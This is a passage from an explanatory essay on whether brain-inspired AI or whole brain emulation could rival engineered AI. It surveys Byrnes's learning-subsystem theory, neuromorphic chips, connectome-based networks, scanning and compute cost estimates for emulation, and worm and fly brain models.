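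Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents a related idea that its author proposed in 2016. Evolution may have given the brain many specific cost functions, which are measures of error that a learner tries to reduce. Different cost functions could train different regions of the cortex, each for something the animal needs to learn.

Byrnes's division greatly reduces what someone would have to reverse-engineer. An AI would need the learning algorithm and the innate drives required for it to become intelligent. He suggests curiosity and perhaps a tendency to attend to human speech, which an ordinary speech detector might provide. It would not need hunger or a fear of spiders. He thinks it wouldn't need human social instincts either, since people with very different social instincts, such as high-functioning sociopaths, still have general intelligence. Leaving out kindness has obvious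 dangers, which a later section discusses. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished* calls understanding the brain well enough to build such an AI a "dramatically easier task" than understanding the brain. Byrnes compares the easier task to knowing how to train a convolutional network.

As evidence, Byrnes points out that the forebrain structures which mostly learn from scratch take up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. Fruit flies also seem to send smells along two routes, one for learning and one for innate reactions. These facts fit his account, but the volumes would be the same if the cortex were full of inherited specialisations. He presents the theory as his own view, not as the consensus of neuroscientists. Zador and colleagues put more weight on inheritance, stressing that animals are born with most of the skills they need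 or can pick them up very quickly. If this dependence on inheritance extends to the cortex, a builder would have to extract far more from the brain than one algorithm and a few drives.

The largest gap in the argument is that nobody has written down the cortex's learning algorithm. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it might take more or less time than that. His uncertainty is reasonable, because nobody can say much about when a discovery will happen.

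### Starting with animals

Whereas Byrnes offers a theory, Zador and his 26 co-authors, among them LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Jeff Hawkins, wanted a research programme. They called the field "NeuroAI" and made an "embodied Turing test" its central challenge. To pass Alan Turing's original test, a machine had to pass for a human in conversation. An artificial beaver, with a robotic or simulated body, would pass the embodied version if it built dams as a real beaver does. Researchers would work up from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates, using the large amounts of behavioural and neural data on each.

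The programme rested on the claim that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching animals, and that the further step to human intelligence would be much smaller. Zador and colleagues inferred this from the fact that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought in very little time. Engineered AI has since progressed in the opposite order. AI systems contribute to research mathematics, while folding laundry at human speed is still only forecast. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI has to master an animal's skills before it can reason. Roboticists may still have something to learn from animals, and the slow progress of robots is some evidence that they do.

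*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, besides matching behaviour, a model's internal activity should resemble a brain's as closely as one individual's brain resembles another's. This is a sensible requirement for a scientific model of the brain, but it would be an odd one for capable AI. Feather and colleagues don't claim that the brain is the upper limit of intelligence.

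Hawkins, who made his name with the PalmPilot handheld computer, has his own programme, the Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of his company Numenta in 2024 and develops open-source software called Monty. The project starts from the cortical column, a cylinder of tissue about half a millimetre wide that runs through the thickness of the cortex. Hawkins proposes that every column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with the location of that sensation on the object. A column connected to a fingertip can learn a model of a mug as the finger moves over it. Many columns then vote on what the object is, so a hand identifies a mug faster than one finger does. Monty's modules work in the same way, and the project has tested them on virtual models of household objects.

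A system that can learn an object from a few touches, then learn another without forgetting the first, would be useful. But Monty is still a long way from general intelligence, and the biology it is based on is disputed. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in 2005 that the cortical column may have no function. If they are right, Monty might still work, but less of its success would come from copying the brain.

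### Spikes and the chips that use them

Other researchers borrow the brain's way of signalling. In an ordinary neural network, every unit passes a number to the next layer at every step, and the chip does the multiplication even when the number contributes nothing. In a spiking network, the units are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons or similar models, which send nothing until they spike, so there is little to compute between spikes. Zador and colleagues explain that this saves energy in brains because a neuron uses several orders of magnitude more energy when it spikes than when it is silent, and neurons in the cortex are silent most of the time.

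Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 save energy by computing only where a spike arrives and by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it. Conventional computers spend much of their energy moving data back and forth. Spiking networks are harder to train than ordinary ones because a spike either happens or doesn't, so a tiny change to a connection usually makes no difference to the output and backpropagation has no slope to follow. Engineers get round this by replacing the sudden jump with a smooth curve during training, or by training an ordinary network and converting it to a spiking one.

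The best results come from small tasks. In *Real-time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Elvin Hajizada and colleagues had a spiking network learn to recognise new objects one after another. The network's accuracy was competitive, and each update took 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules. The best alternative on a small graphics processor took 23.2 milliseconds and 281 millijoules, about 5,600 times as much energy.

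The advantage was far smaller for language. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Steven Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to the same chip. They reported up to three times the speed and half the energy of comparable models on a small graphics processor, and called the results preliminary. Halving energy use is worthwhile, but ordinary improvements to chips and software can save as much. The model was also very small by current standards.

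In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described SpikingBrain, a larger pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. In the smaller model, their spiking scheme left about 69% of the signals at zero. They ran it on graphics processors, which gain little from those zeros, so the energy savings are projections. They built it by converting an existing conventional model and training it further, so most of its language ability came from engineered AI.

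### What a fly's wiring adds

A more direct way of borrowing from the brain is to put an animal's connectome inside an AI system. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological Processing Units*, did this with the larva of a fruit fly, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections between them. Their network updates itself by a simple rule:

x(t+1) = f(W · x(t) + input)

The list x holds the activity of every neuron, f sets negative values to zero, and W is the fly's wiring, with each connection's strength taken from the number of synapses. Yu and colleagues kept W fixed and trained only the layers that feed data in and read answers out.

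The network identified 98% of handwritten digits, compared with 97% for a network of the same size whose fixed middle part was random. On small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, it scored 58% against 52%. It is surprising that wiring that evolved to move a maggot towards food classifies photographs even slightly better than random wiring, but both scores are far below those of ordinary convolutional networks, which pass 90% on the same photographs. When Yu and colleagues enlarged the network with artificial neurons that matched the fly's wiring only statistically, accuracy rose. This suggests that general patterns in the wiring account for much of the network's performance, which would support building AI on the brain's principles rather than copying its exact wiring.

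Their chess results should be read with more caution. After training on 10,000 games, a version with 233,000 trainable parameters solved 59% of chess puzzles, far more than conventional models managed with so little data. But its input layer already marked every potential move and whether it was legal, a capture or a defence. Much of the chess knowledge therefore came from the programmers, so it's hard to say how much the fly brain contributed. Training on a hundred times as many games raised the score only to 63%.

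A network with fewer parameters can also require more computation. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a family of image-recognition networks modeled on the adult fly's visual system. They need more arithmetic operations than ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, because signals pass repeatedly through the same connections.

### Money and living neurons

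Investors have nonetheless begun to put large sums into the approach. The largest investment is in Flourish, which Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create Internet Explorer, founded in 2025 with the former Amazon executive Rob Williams. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company is valued at $2.5 billion and that Bezos provided about a fifth of the round's funding. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) notes that Reardon is a venture partner at Lux Capital, one of the main investors, so the valuation is not entirely independent.

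Flourish plans a laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns. It wants to cut AI's power use by more than a factor of ten and reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it intends to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices. The company appears to have published no research so far. The closest published work is the fly-larva study. One of its authors works at Catalio, another Flourish investor, and three others list Pomegranate Intelligence, a Baltimore company, as an affiliation.

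Flourish says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so that implies a 600-watt card. The comparison doesn't measure how much useful thinking each does. Some scientists would rather see public or philanthropic money in the field. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* calls for a dedicated institution, on the grounds that existing ones can't coordinate neuroscience and AI at sufficient scale.

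A few groups compute with living cells instead of imitating them. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs in Melbourne connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified game of Pong. The cells received a predictable signal when they hit the ball and an unpredictable one when they missed. Their rallies got longer within five minutes, though they never played well. The Biological Computing Co. (2026) has raised $25 million to pass images and video through cultured neurons and feed the decoded activity to conventional AI models. It claims better performance at lower computing cost, but its launch announcement contains no measurements.

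### The bitter lesson and the child's hundred million words

The best-known objection to this case comes from Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their knowledge of the problem or of how people think, which helped for a while and was satisfying. Then others overtook them with general methods, either search or learning, that could use far more computation. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, he argued, building in human knowledge is usually a waste of time and can even get in the way.

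Convolutional networks, the clearest success of neuroscience in AI, later lost their advantage when engineers had enough training data. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested an image classifier without the convolutional structure. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. What engineers had learned from the cat's visual cortex was a good substitute for data when they had less of it.

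This objection applies less to Byrnes's proposal than to the fly networks. Sutton objects to researchers building in knowledge by hand, and a frozen connectome is full of built-in knowledge, even though it came from evolution. The learning subsystem in Byrnes's proposal starts with almost no content and improves with experience and size. If somebody discovered its algorithm, it would be the kind of general method Sutton recommends. Only the drives would need designing, and every developer who uses reinforcement learning already has to choose a reward.

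Sutton could answer that engineers already have general methods, so they don't need to look for another in the brain. The usual reply is that the brain's method must be better because it needs much less energy and data.

The energy comparison is less impressive than it first looks. Zador and colleagues put the energy used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 300 times the roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours a 20-watt brain uses in its first twenty years. But a company trains a model once and can run as many copies as its hardware allows, whereas every human needs a separate education. The brains of 300 people use about as much energy by age twenty as GPT-3's training did.

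The better argument is that people learn language from far fewer words than language models do. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on little text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Children also see and touch things, which gives them information that GPT-3 never had, and they inherit whatever evolution has built into the brain. But that inheritance has to fit into the genome's 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. So it's reasonable to think that the brain's way of learning is more efficient than GPT-3's.

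The value of learning from less data depends on the task. Text is plentiful, so a company that can buy 300 billion words has little need to manage with 100 million. Robots and specialised jobs offer far fewer examples, so a system that needed less data would be very valuable there. Children are evidence that such a system is possible, but engineers may find the method, or one just as good, without studying the brain and before neuroscientists do.

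## The case that engineered AI arrives first and costs less

Engineered AI has a head start towards general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Engineers can sell AI without finding out how children learn. Their systems already earn money and improve every year, while an emulated person can't do any work until the whole copy functions.

PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*, a short AI-written summary, describes a 2026 memo by an author identified only by a username. The author expects general AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. At the present pace, a human brain emulation would take much longer. General AI might then help scientists build one in a year or more, but running each emulation would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as hiring a human worker.

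The author took most of the data from the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues and used the AI model Claude extensively for rough calculations and writing. Claude wrote most of the appendices, and some of the figures in them are wrong.

### What engineered AI can already do

In July 2025 an experimental Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. That September, OpenAI's systems solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. In October 2025 Schons wrote that language models had surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks. The boldest claim from 2026 is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Mowshowitz credits to Claude and Levent Alpoge. If the proof is correct, it surpasses all earlier results.

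These results come from mathematics and programming, where answers are fairly easy to check, so they probably make engineered AI look closer to general ability than it is. The memo's appendices show a more ordinary level of reliability. One of them describes technicians swelling a block of brain tissue 1 millimetre wide to 16 times its width, and gives the result as 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres. This error increases the gel that the laboratory in the calculation has to hold at a time from about 26 litres to about 26 cubic metres.

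An AI system that does much of an analyst's work is far more useful than any existing emulation, even if it sometimes misplaces a decimal point. Schons likens touring today's emulated animals to visiting "the world's most disappointing zoo", despite wanting the field to succeed.

### What it would cost to scan a human brain

Scanning is the easiest part of emulation to price, because its cost depends mostly on how many microscopes run and for how long. A microscope-year is the work one microscope does in a year.

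An electron microscope scans a thin slice of tissue with a beam of electrons, which shows much finer detail than light can. The fastest machines use many beams at once and record 100 to 200 million points a second. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. If each point represents a cube 10 nanometres wide, the whole brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ points, and a machine recording 200 million a second would take 79 years to record them all.

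The memo gives almost the same number, 80 microscope-years, but presents it as a measurement, stating that 20 machines "took roughly four years" to scan a mouse brain. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in this way. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of mouse brain anyone has densely reconstructed is 1 cubic millimetre, and current projects aim for 10. The memo's figure probably goes back to a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. According to Schons, the report estimated that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years, or 100 microscope-years.

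A human brain is about 2,400 times as large as a mouse's, so the memo's figure scales up to roughly 190,000 microscope-years. The Wellcome figure gives 240,000, and the slower recording speed of 100 million points a second gives 380,000. Finishing 190,000 microscope-years of work in five years would take 38,000 machines. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost between $19 billion and $380 billion, plus about as much again for maintenance. The author's round figure of $100 billion is reasonable, but it could easily be several times too low or too high.

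Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. Technicians soak the fixed tissue in a gel that absorbs water, chemically loosen the proteins so the tissue can stretch evenly, and then add water. The gel swells and pulls the parts of each cell apart. Once the tissue is about 16 times its original width, an ordinary light microscope can distinguish parts that were originally about 20 nanometres apart. Technicians can also label four to six proteins in one pass, and up to 20 by repeating the staining.

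The best demonstration so far scanned 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would scan about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years, far more than with electron microscopes. The memo's lower figure depends on a faster kind of light microscope that records 56 times as many points a second, but not yet at a fine enough resolution to trace neurons. If it could match the slower method's resolution at that speed, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. At up to $250,000 each, enough microscopes to finish the scan in one year would cost up to $4 billion.

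| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Cost in the memo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | About $100 billion | Scaled up from a projection for the mouse |
| Expansion microscopy at its demonstrated speed | 900,000 | Not given | A sample of 0.001 cubic millimetres |
| Expansion microscopy with faster microscopes | 16,000 | About $4 billion | Nobody has combined the two techniques |

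The $4 billion covers only the microscopes. The author allows for another 1,000 to 2,000 workers and for data storage. Renting storage for a year would cost $2.4 billion if the images took up one zettabyte (a billion terabytes) and software could compress them a hundredfold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which would raise the rent to between $4.8 billion and $6.7 billion.

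The difference is far bigger for the computing needed to trace neurons through the images. An appendix to the memo estimates this at 30 to 300 chip-years, or at most about $5 million, for a whole human brain. But Schons writes that a mouse brain would take 1,000 graphics processors one to two years with current methods. A brain 2,400 times as large would take 2.4 to 4.8 million processor-years. At $2 per processor-hour, that would cost $42 billion to $84 billion, or 10 to 21 times as much as the $4 billion for microscopes.

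People would then have to correct the software's mistakes. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, a year's work for 150 million people. Schons assumes that AI will soon do nearly all of this checking, but still extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for the first human connectome at today's equipment prices, and tens of billions for each one after that. His figure is a better guide to present costs than the memo's $4 billion, which depends on a microscope that nobody has built.

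### When a human emulation could exist

Schons also gives the most specific recent forecast. He expects a convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both dates depend on researchers first succeeding with an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish.

He calls these estimates optimistic and gives them very wide error bars. The costs could easily be ten times as high. A mouse emulation could take ten more years and a human one 20 to 50 more, so the first human emulation might not arrive until between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His budget of tens of billions of dollars also requires prices to fall, since it would not cover a $100 billion connectome.

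The first human emulation would probably be a generic human brain without any one person's memories. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains because they can't collect enough from one. Copying an individual would be a further step, and he doesn't estimate when it will happen.

The memo's author thinks the emulation in this forecast would also be unable to learn. That may be unfair, because Schons lists changes in the brain's wiring among the requirements for a viable emulation. But the published estimates of computing power leave out long-term learning.

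Forecasts for general AI overlap very little with these dates. Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence is 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Even if Erdil is right, engineered AI would arrive most of a decade before the optimistic date for an emulation. For emulation to come first, AI progress would have to slow sharply while neuroscience advanced faster than one of its own enthusiasts forecasts. The author claims that everyone who has thought about the question seems to agree that engineered AI will come first. Hanson expected the opposite, though his reason was the slowness of AI research.

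### If general AI came first

General AI could speed up neuroscience, so the author also asks how soon an emulation could follow it. Software work would become almost free, but the biology would still take time, in three stages:

1. Scientists work out how neurons respond and how they change with experience. They grow human neurons in dishes, which takes one to three months per batch, then stimulate them and measure what happens. Two batches might be enough if computer simulations can replace most of the experiments. This stage takes 3 to 12 months.
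2. They scan and emulate at least one mouse, and compare the emulation's behaviour with a real mouse's. This takes 2 to 4 months.
3. They prepare and scan a human brain, which takes another 2 to 4 months.

Each stage depends mostly on the one before. They shouldn't destroy a human brain, for instance, until the mouse has shown that the scan captures the right information. Added together, the stages take 7 to 20 months. The author describes six months as very optimistic and more than twelve as realistic. (The memo's summary instead predicts a gap of several years, which these steps don't support.)

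Even 20 months may be too short. To do 16,000 microscope-years of work in two to four months, the project would need 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes of a kind that doesn't exist yet. The world's factories currently make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. General AI could help design and run new factories, but someone would have to start building them before the mouse experiments showed which kind of scan was needed. If those experiments turned up a protein that the microscopes couldn't detect, some of the machines would be useless.

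The author doubts that a superintelligent system would invent a better method of scanning, because the information is spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue in details about 15 nanometres across. Microscopes that can image individual cells in a living brain reach only about a millimetre below the surface, and any method that left the brain alive would have to get petabytes of data out through the tissue without harming it. These are good reasons to expect scanning to remain slow and destructive, but they are not proof. The author admits to not having tried very hard to think of alternatives, such as microscopic robots.

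### The price of an hour's thought

The estimate of the computing power needed to run an emulation is based on a fairly detailed model with five compartments per neuron. Each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses requires about 80,000 operations a second, so together they need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The 86 billion neurons account for only 2% of the computation. The total is close to the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate.

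The memo measures hardware in H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 for AI data centres. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second of the kind that a brain model needs. (Its advertised speed is much higher, but that applies to multiplying large tables of numbers, which language models do constantly and brain models don't.) Simple division gives the number of chips for an emulation that thinks at normal human speed:

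1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 209,000

A straightforward program would need even more, because it would spend most of its time fetching data. It would look up every synapse 10,000 times a second, although neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second and almost nothing changes between lookups. A better program would update a synapse only when a spike arrived. The author estimates that this would make the whole emulation 10 to 50 times faster, and that storing numbers less precisely would double the speed again. About 5,000 chips could then do the arithmetic.

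But 5,000 chips could not hold the brain. The state of all the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes, and the chips have to keep all of it in memory, including the synapses that are doing nothing. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips and 5 petabytes would fill 62,500. The memo's headline range is 10,000 to 40,000. Most of that range requires the program to delete synapses:

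| Case in the memo | Memory needed | Chips by division | Chips in the memo | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: no synapses deleted | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central: some deleted | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Optimistic: most deleted | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Pruning would remove the weakest 50% to 90% of synapses, on the assumption that the brain would work almost as well without them. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and a person's fainter memories might depend on weak synapses. The safer estimate for a faithful copy is therefore 37,500 to 62,500 chips, costing $75,000 to $125,000 an hour.

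Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, but this doesn't confirm the memo's central figure, because his total of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s requires each chip to do 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than seven times what the memo allows for an H100. Newer chips would reduce the count. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 10,000 to 17,000 of them could hold 3 to 5 petabytes, though each costs more than an H100.

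In the central case, an emulation thinking at normal speed would need 20,000 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, it would cost $40,000 an hour, about 200 times as much as a senior professional at about $200. A working year of 2,000 hours would cost $80 million instead of about $400,000.

The author thinks the same chips might run an emulation at up to five times human speed, which would lower the price to $8,000 per hour of thought, or 40 times the professional's. Much higher speeds look impossible on this hardware. The program advances the brain in steps of a ten-thousandth of a second. At five times normal speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds (millionths of a second), and calculating the neurons alone takes 11 microseconds. At ten times normal speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short. In 1994, Hanson imagined a 260-fold speed-up.

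Even five times human speed would be far faster than anyone has managed. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a human-scale model on about 14,000 graphics processors, and it took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, 120 times slower than real time. The processors spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another. The model's neurons were simpler than those in the memo, and each had about 600 synapses instead of 2,000.

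These prices are for today's hardware. If emulations come late, they will run on cheaper computers, so the memo's two main claims partly undercut each other. In Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, the price of ordinary computing falls tenfold every 6.4 years. If that trend continued and applied to memory too, a 200-fold price difference would disappear in about 15 years. By 2048, near the date Schons gives, the hour of emulation priced at $40,000 would cost about $15. Emulations would be far more expensive than people if they arrived in the next few years, but might well be cheaper by the late 2040s.

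Emulations would still be expensive compared with engineered AI, which would run on the same cheaper chips. If one copy of a leading AI model occupies 8 to 16 H100s, the hardware for a single emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. An AI model can write a 2,000-word report for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, a difference of about a millionfold. This comparison exaggerates current AI's advantage, because its report may be worse than an expert's. But once engineered AI could match the expert, employers would have little reason to pay for an emulation unless they needed a particular person or specifically needed a human.

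### More money and help from AI

Supporters of emulation can reply that it looks slow because it gets little funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Funding for all basic neuroscience has averaged about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, while technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

Zanichelli and colleagues list what larger sums could buy. About $100 million would pay for a first mouse connectome or an attempt to emulate an insect's brain, and $1 billion would pay for an attempt to emulate a mouse's. For a human brain, they propose an international coalition with more than $10 billion, but only "in about a decade or more", so even these advocates of funding don't think the field could use the money on a human brain now.

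According to the memo, spending on the scale of AI would bring emulation forward, but such spending is unlikely. A field of 500 people would need years to train staff and set up laboratories before it could spend $1 billion well. Microscopes are also easier to buy than knowledge of how neurons change. The memo estimates that a million measurements of such changes would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed.

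A stronger reply is that AI is already helping. In May 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that learned what real neurons look like from thousands of correctly traced ones, so it can reject implausible connections. Schons credits it with reducing human checking about 80-fold. The same reduction would cut the 300 billion hours of checking for a human brain to nearly 4 billion, or a year's work for about two million people. He now thinks the mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, whereas the Wellcome report allowed up to 17 years and $7 billion to $21 billion for checking alone.

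That is a huge change in three years, and forecasters who ignored it would be too pessimistic about emulation. Schons still doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much. The process has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many consist of handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. If AI made half of the steps instantaneous and didn't change the rest, the work would go only twice as fast. The AI speeding up this work is also engineered AI, so as it gets better at neuroscience, emulation might arrive sooner, but it becomes more likely that general AI already exists.

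### Smaller copies of the copy

Another reply is that nobody would have to run the expensive emulation for long. Engineers often train a small AI model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. They could likewise record what an emulation does and train a smaller network to imitate it. This may save a lot of computing power, because some estimates of how much human thought requires, such as Joseph Carlsmith's, are far below what simulating every synapse would take.

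How well this works depends on the data available to train the smaller network. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a replacement for each region on its incoming and outgoing spikes. A brain produces an enormous number of spikes every second, so the training might be quick. If engineers could use only what the emulated person said and did, they would collect data far more slowly.

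The author guesses that engineers could cheaply reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but is much less confident that they could reproduce how the person's beliefs and memories develop over months. To learn that, the small network might need recordings of the emulation living through those months. At $40,000 an hour, running the emulation for a year at normal speed would cost $350 million. It would also put an emulated person through a year of experience to produce training data, which would be hard to defend if that person could suffer.

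A network that had learned only from behaviour would be a simulation rather than an emulation. An employer might not care about the difference, but would then be choosing between two kinds of engineered network, one of which had to imitate a human brain, including the parts that control breathing and balance. There is no obvious reason to expect the brain-imitating network to be cheaper.

### A halt to AI development

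Governments could also agree to halt AI development because it had become too dangerous, which would give emulation time to catch up. The memo's author considers this the best case for investing in emulation and calculates how much an early investment would help.

Suppose that a halt has the same chance h of collapsing every month, and that an emulation takes T months to build. The halt lasts long enough with a probability of e^(−hT). Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the halt would have collapsed in the time saved, and the chance of that is approximately:

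V ≈ h · Δ · e^(−hT)

If h is very small, the halt lasts anyway, so the time saved doesn't matter. If h is large, the halt collapses long before the emulation is ready. V is greatest when h = 1/T, which gives V = Δ/(e·T). The author assumes that an emulation takes 12 months (T) and that spending $100 million beforehand saves 0.3 months (Δ). V is then at most 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

The author also gives only a 1% chance to a world in which emulations are useful and governments can sustain a halt. That figure is the product of two guesses of 10%, so it reflects little more than the author's opinion. A reader who gave each condition a 50% chance would get 25%.

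The 12-month figure matters more than the guesses because it applies only if general AI already exists and scientists may use it during the halt. If governments stopped AI development before general AI existed, emulation would take as long as it would have anyway. On the optimistic forecast, that is more than twenty years. A halt that lasted twenty years on average, with the same risk of collapse every month, would have only a 37% chance of lasting twenty years. So supporters who count on a halt need one that lasts about a generation, or one that stops the development of stronger AI after general AI exists but lets neuroscientists use the AI that already exists.

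## How much biological detail a working emulation needs

Schons's dates for emulating a mouse and then a human depend on researchers first succeeding with a smaller animal. Nobody has done that yet, but several groups have built models of worms, flies, fish and parts of the mouse brain. These models' failures give some idea of which biological details an emulation needs.

### Why 302 neurons are still too many

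In 1986, White, Brenner and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long roundworm. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. An ordinary computer can easily run a model of that size, but forty years later nobody has a program that reproduces everything a worm does.

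One reason is that the map doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most of the worm's neurons probably signal with voltages that rise and fall smoothly rather than with spikes, and how the voltage changes depends on each cell's ion channels. To measure this, researchers have to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and attach an electrode to one cell at a time. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have done this for only a small part of the nervous system, so modellers borrow many values from other species.

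Worms also differ from one another. White and Brenner built their map from pieces of five animals, and later maps show that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A modeller who combines one worm's wiring with recordings from another may be mixing two different circuits.

The most serious problem is that many signals don't follow the wiring. Bentley, Branicky and Barnes (2016), in *The multilayer connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used data on gene activity to work out which neurons release monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, and some of the neuropeptides, and which neurons can detect them. The resulting signaling networks overlapped very little with the synaptic wiring.

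Randi and colleagues then tested how signals spread, in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022). They activated neurons one at a time with light and measured the responses of the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons were releasing chemicals outside their synapses. These chemicals could activate other neurons within seconds, so a modeller can't treat them as a slow background influence. But Randi and colleagues point out that the worm's small size suits this kind of signalling, which may be slower, weaker or more local in a mammal's larger brain.

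OpenWorm, an international collaboration that began in 2011, tried to simulate the worm anyway. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, described its aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. A later overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how the project connected c302, a model of the nervous system, to Sibernetic, a model of the worm's soft body moving through fluid or gel. The virtual worm could crawl, but signals went only from the neurons to the body, so it couldn't sense touch. Finding food and learning remained future goals.

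BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, closed that loop. Its virtual worm senses a chemical, moves its 96 muscles and senses the chemical again from its new position, and it zigzags towards the source as a real worm does. The neurons are very detailed, with 14 types of ion channel, but there are only 136 of them, and Zhao and colleagues checked the electrical behaviour of just five against recordings. They adjusted the properties of the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in living worms. A typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a mean squared error of 0.076).

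BAAIWorm is the better model of a moving worm, but it isn't an emulation. It leaves out more than half of the neurons. It also leaves out all of the neuropeptides, as does every other worm model in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. Its makers tuned the synapses to fit the recordings, so the fit is weak evidence that the synapses are right.

Other researchers have trained ordinary neural networks to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling its biology. Simeon and colleagues used recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if the error keeps falling with more data as it has so far. Even then, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because its internal workings would not have to match the worm's.

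### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has far more neurons than the worm, but they are easier to model in one respect: many of them spike. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took a map of an adult female's brain and turned all 127,400 neurons into identical leaky integrate-and-fire units. They used software predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited its neighbours. Each neuron's voltage follows the usual equation for such a unit, but its input g fades over time:

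τ · dg/dt = −g

When another neuron spikes, the input g jumps up by W for each excitatory synapse between the two neurons, or down by W for each inhibitory one. The input then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows more slowly, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and spikes at −45 millivolts.

Shiu and colleagues took every value except W from earlier work. They set W to 0.275 millivolts so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube, at about 80% of its maximum rate. Because the input fades before the voltage fully responds, one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts at its peak. A resting neuron therefore fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 synapses at once, or in rapid series through fewer.

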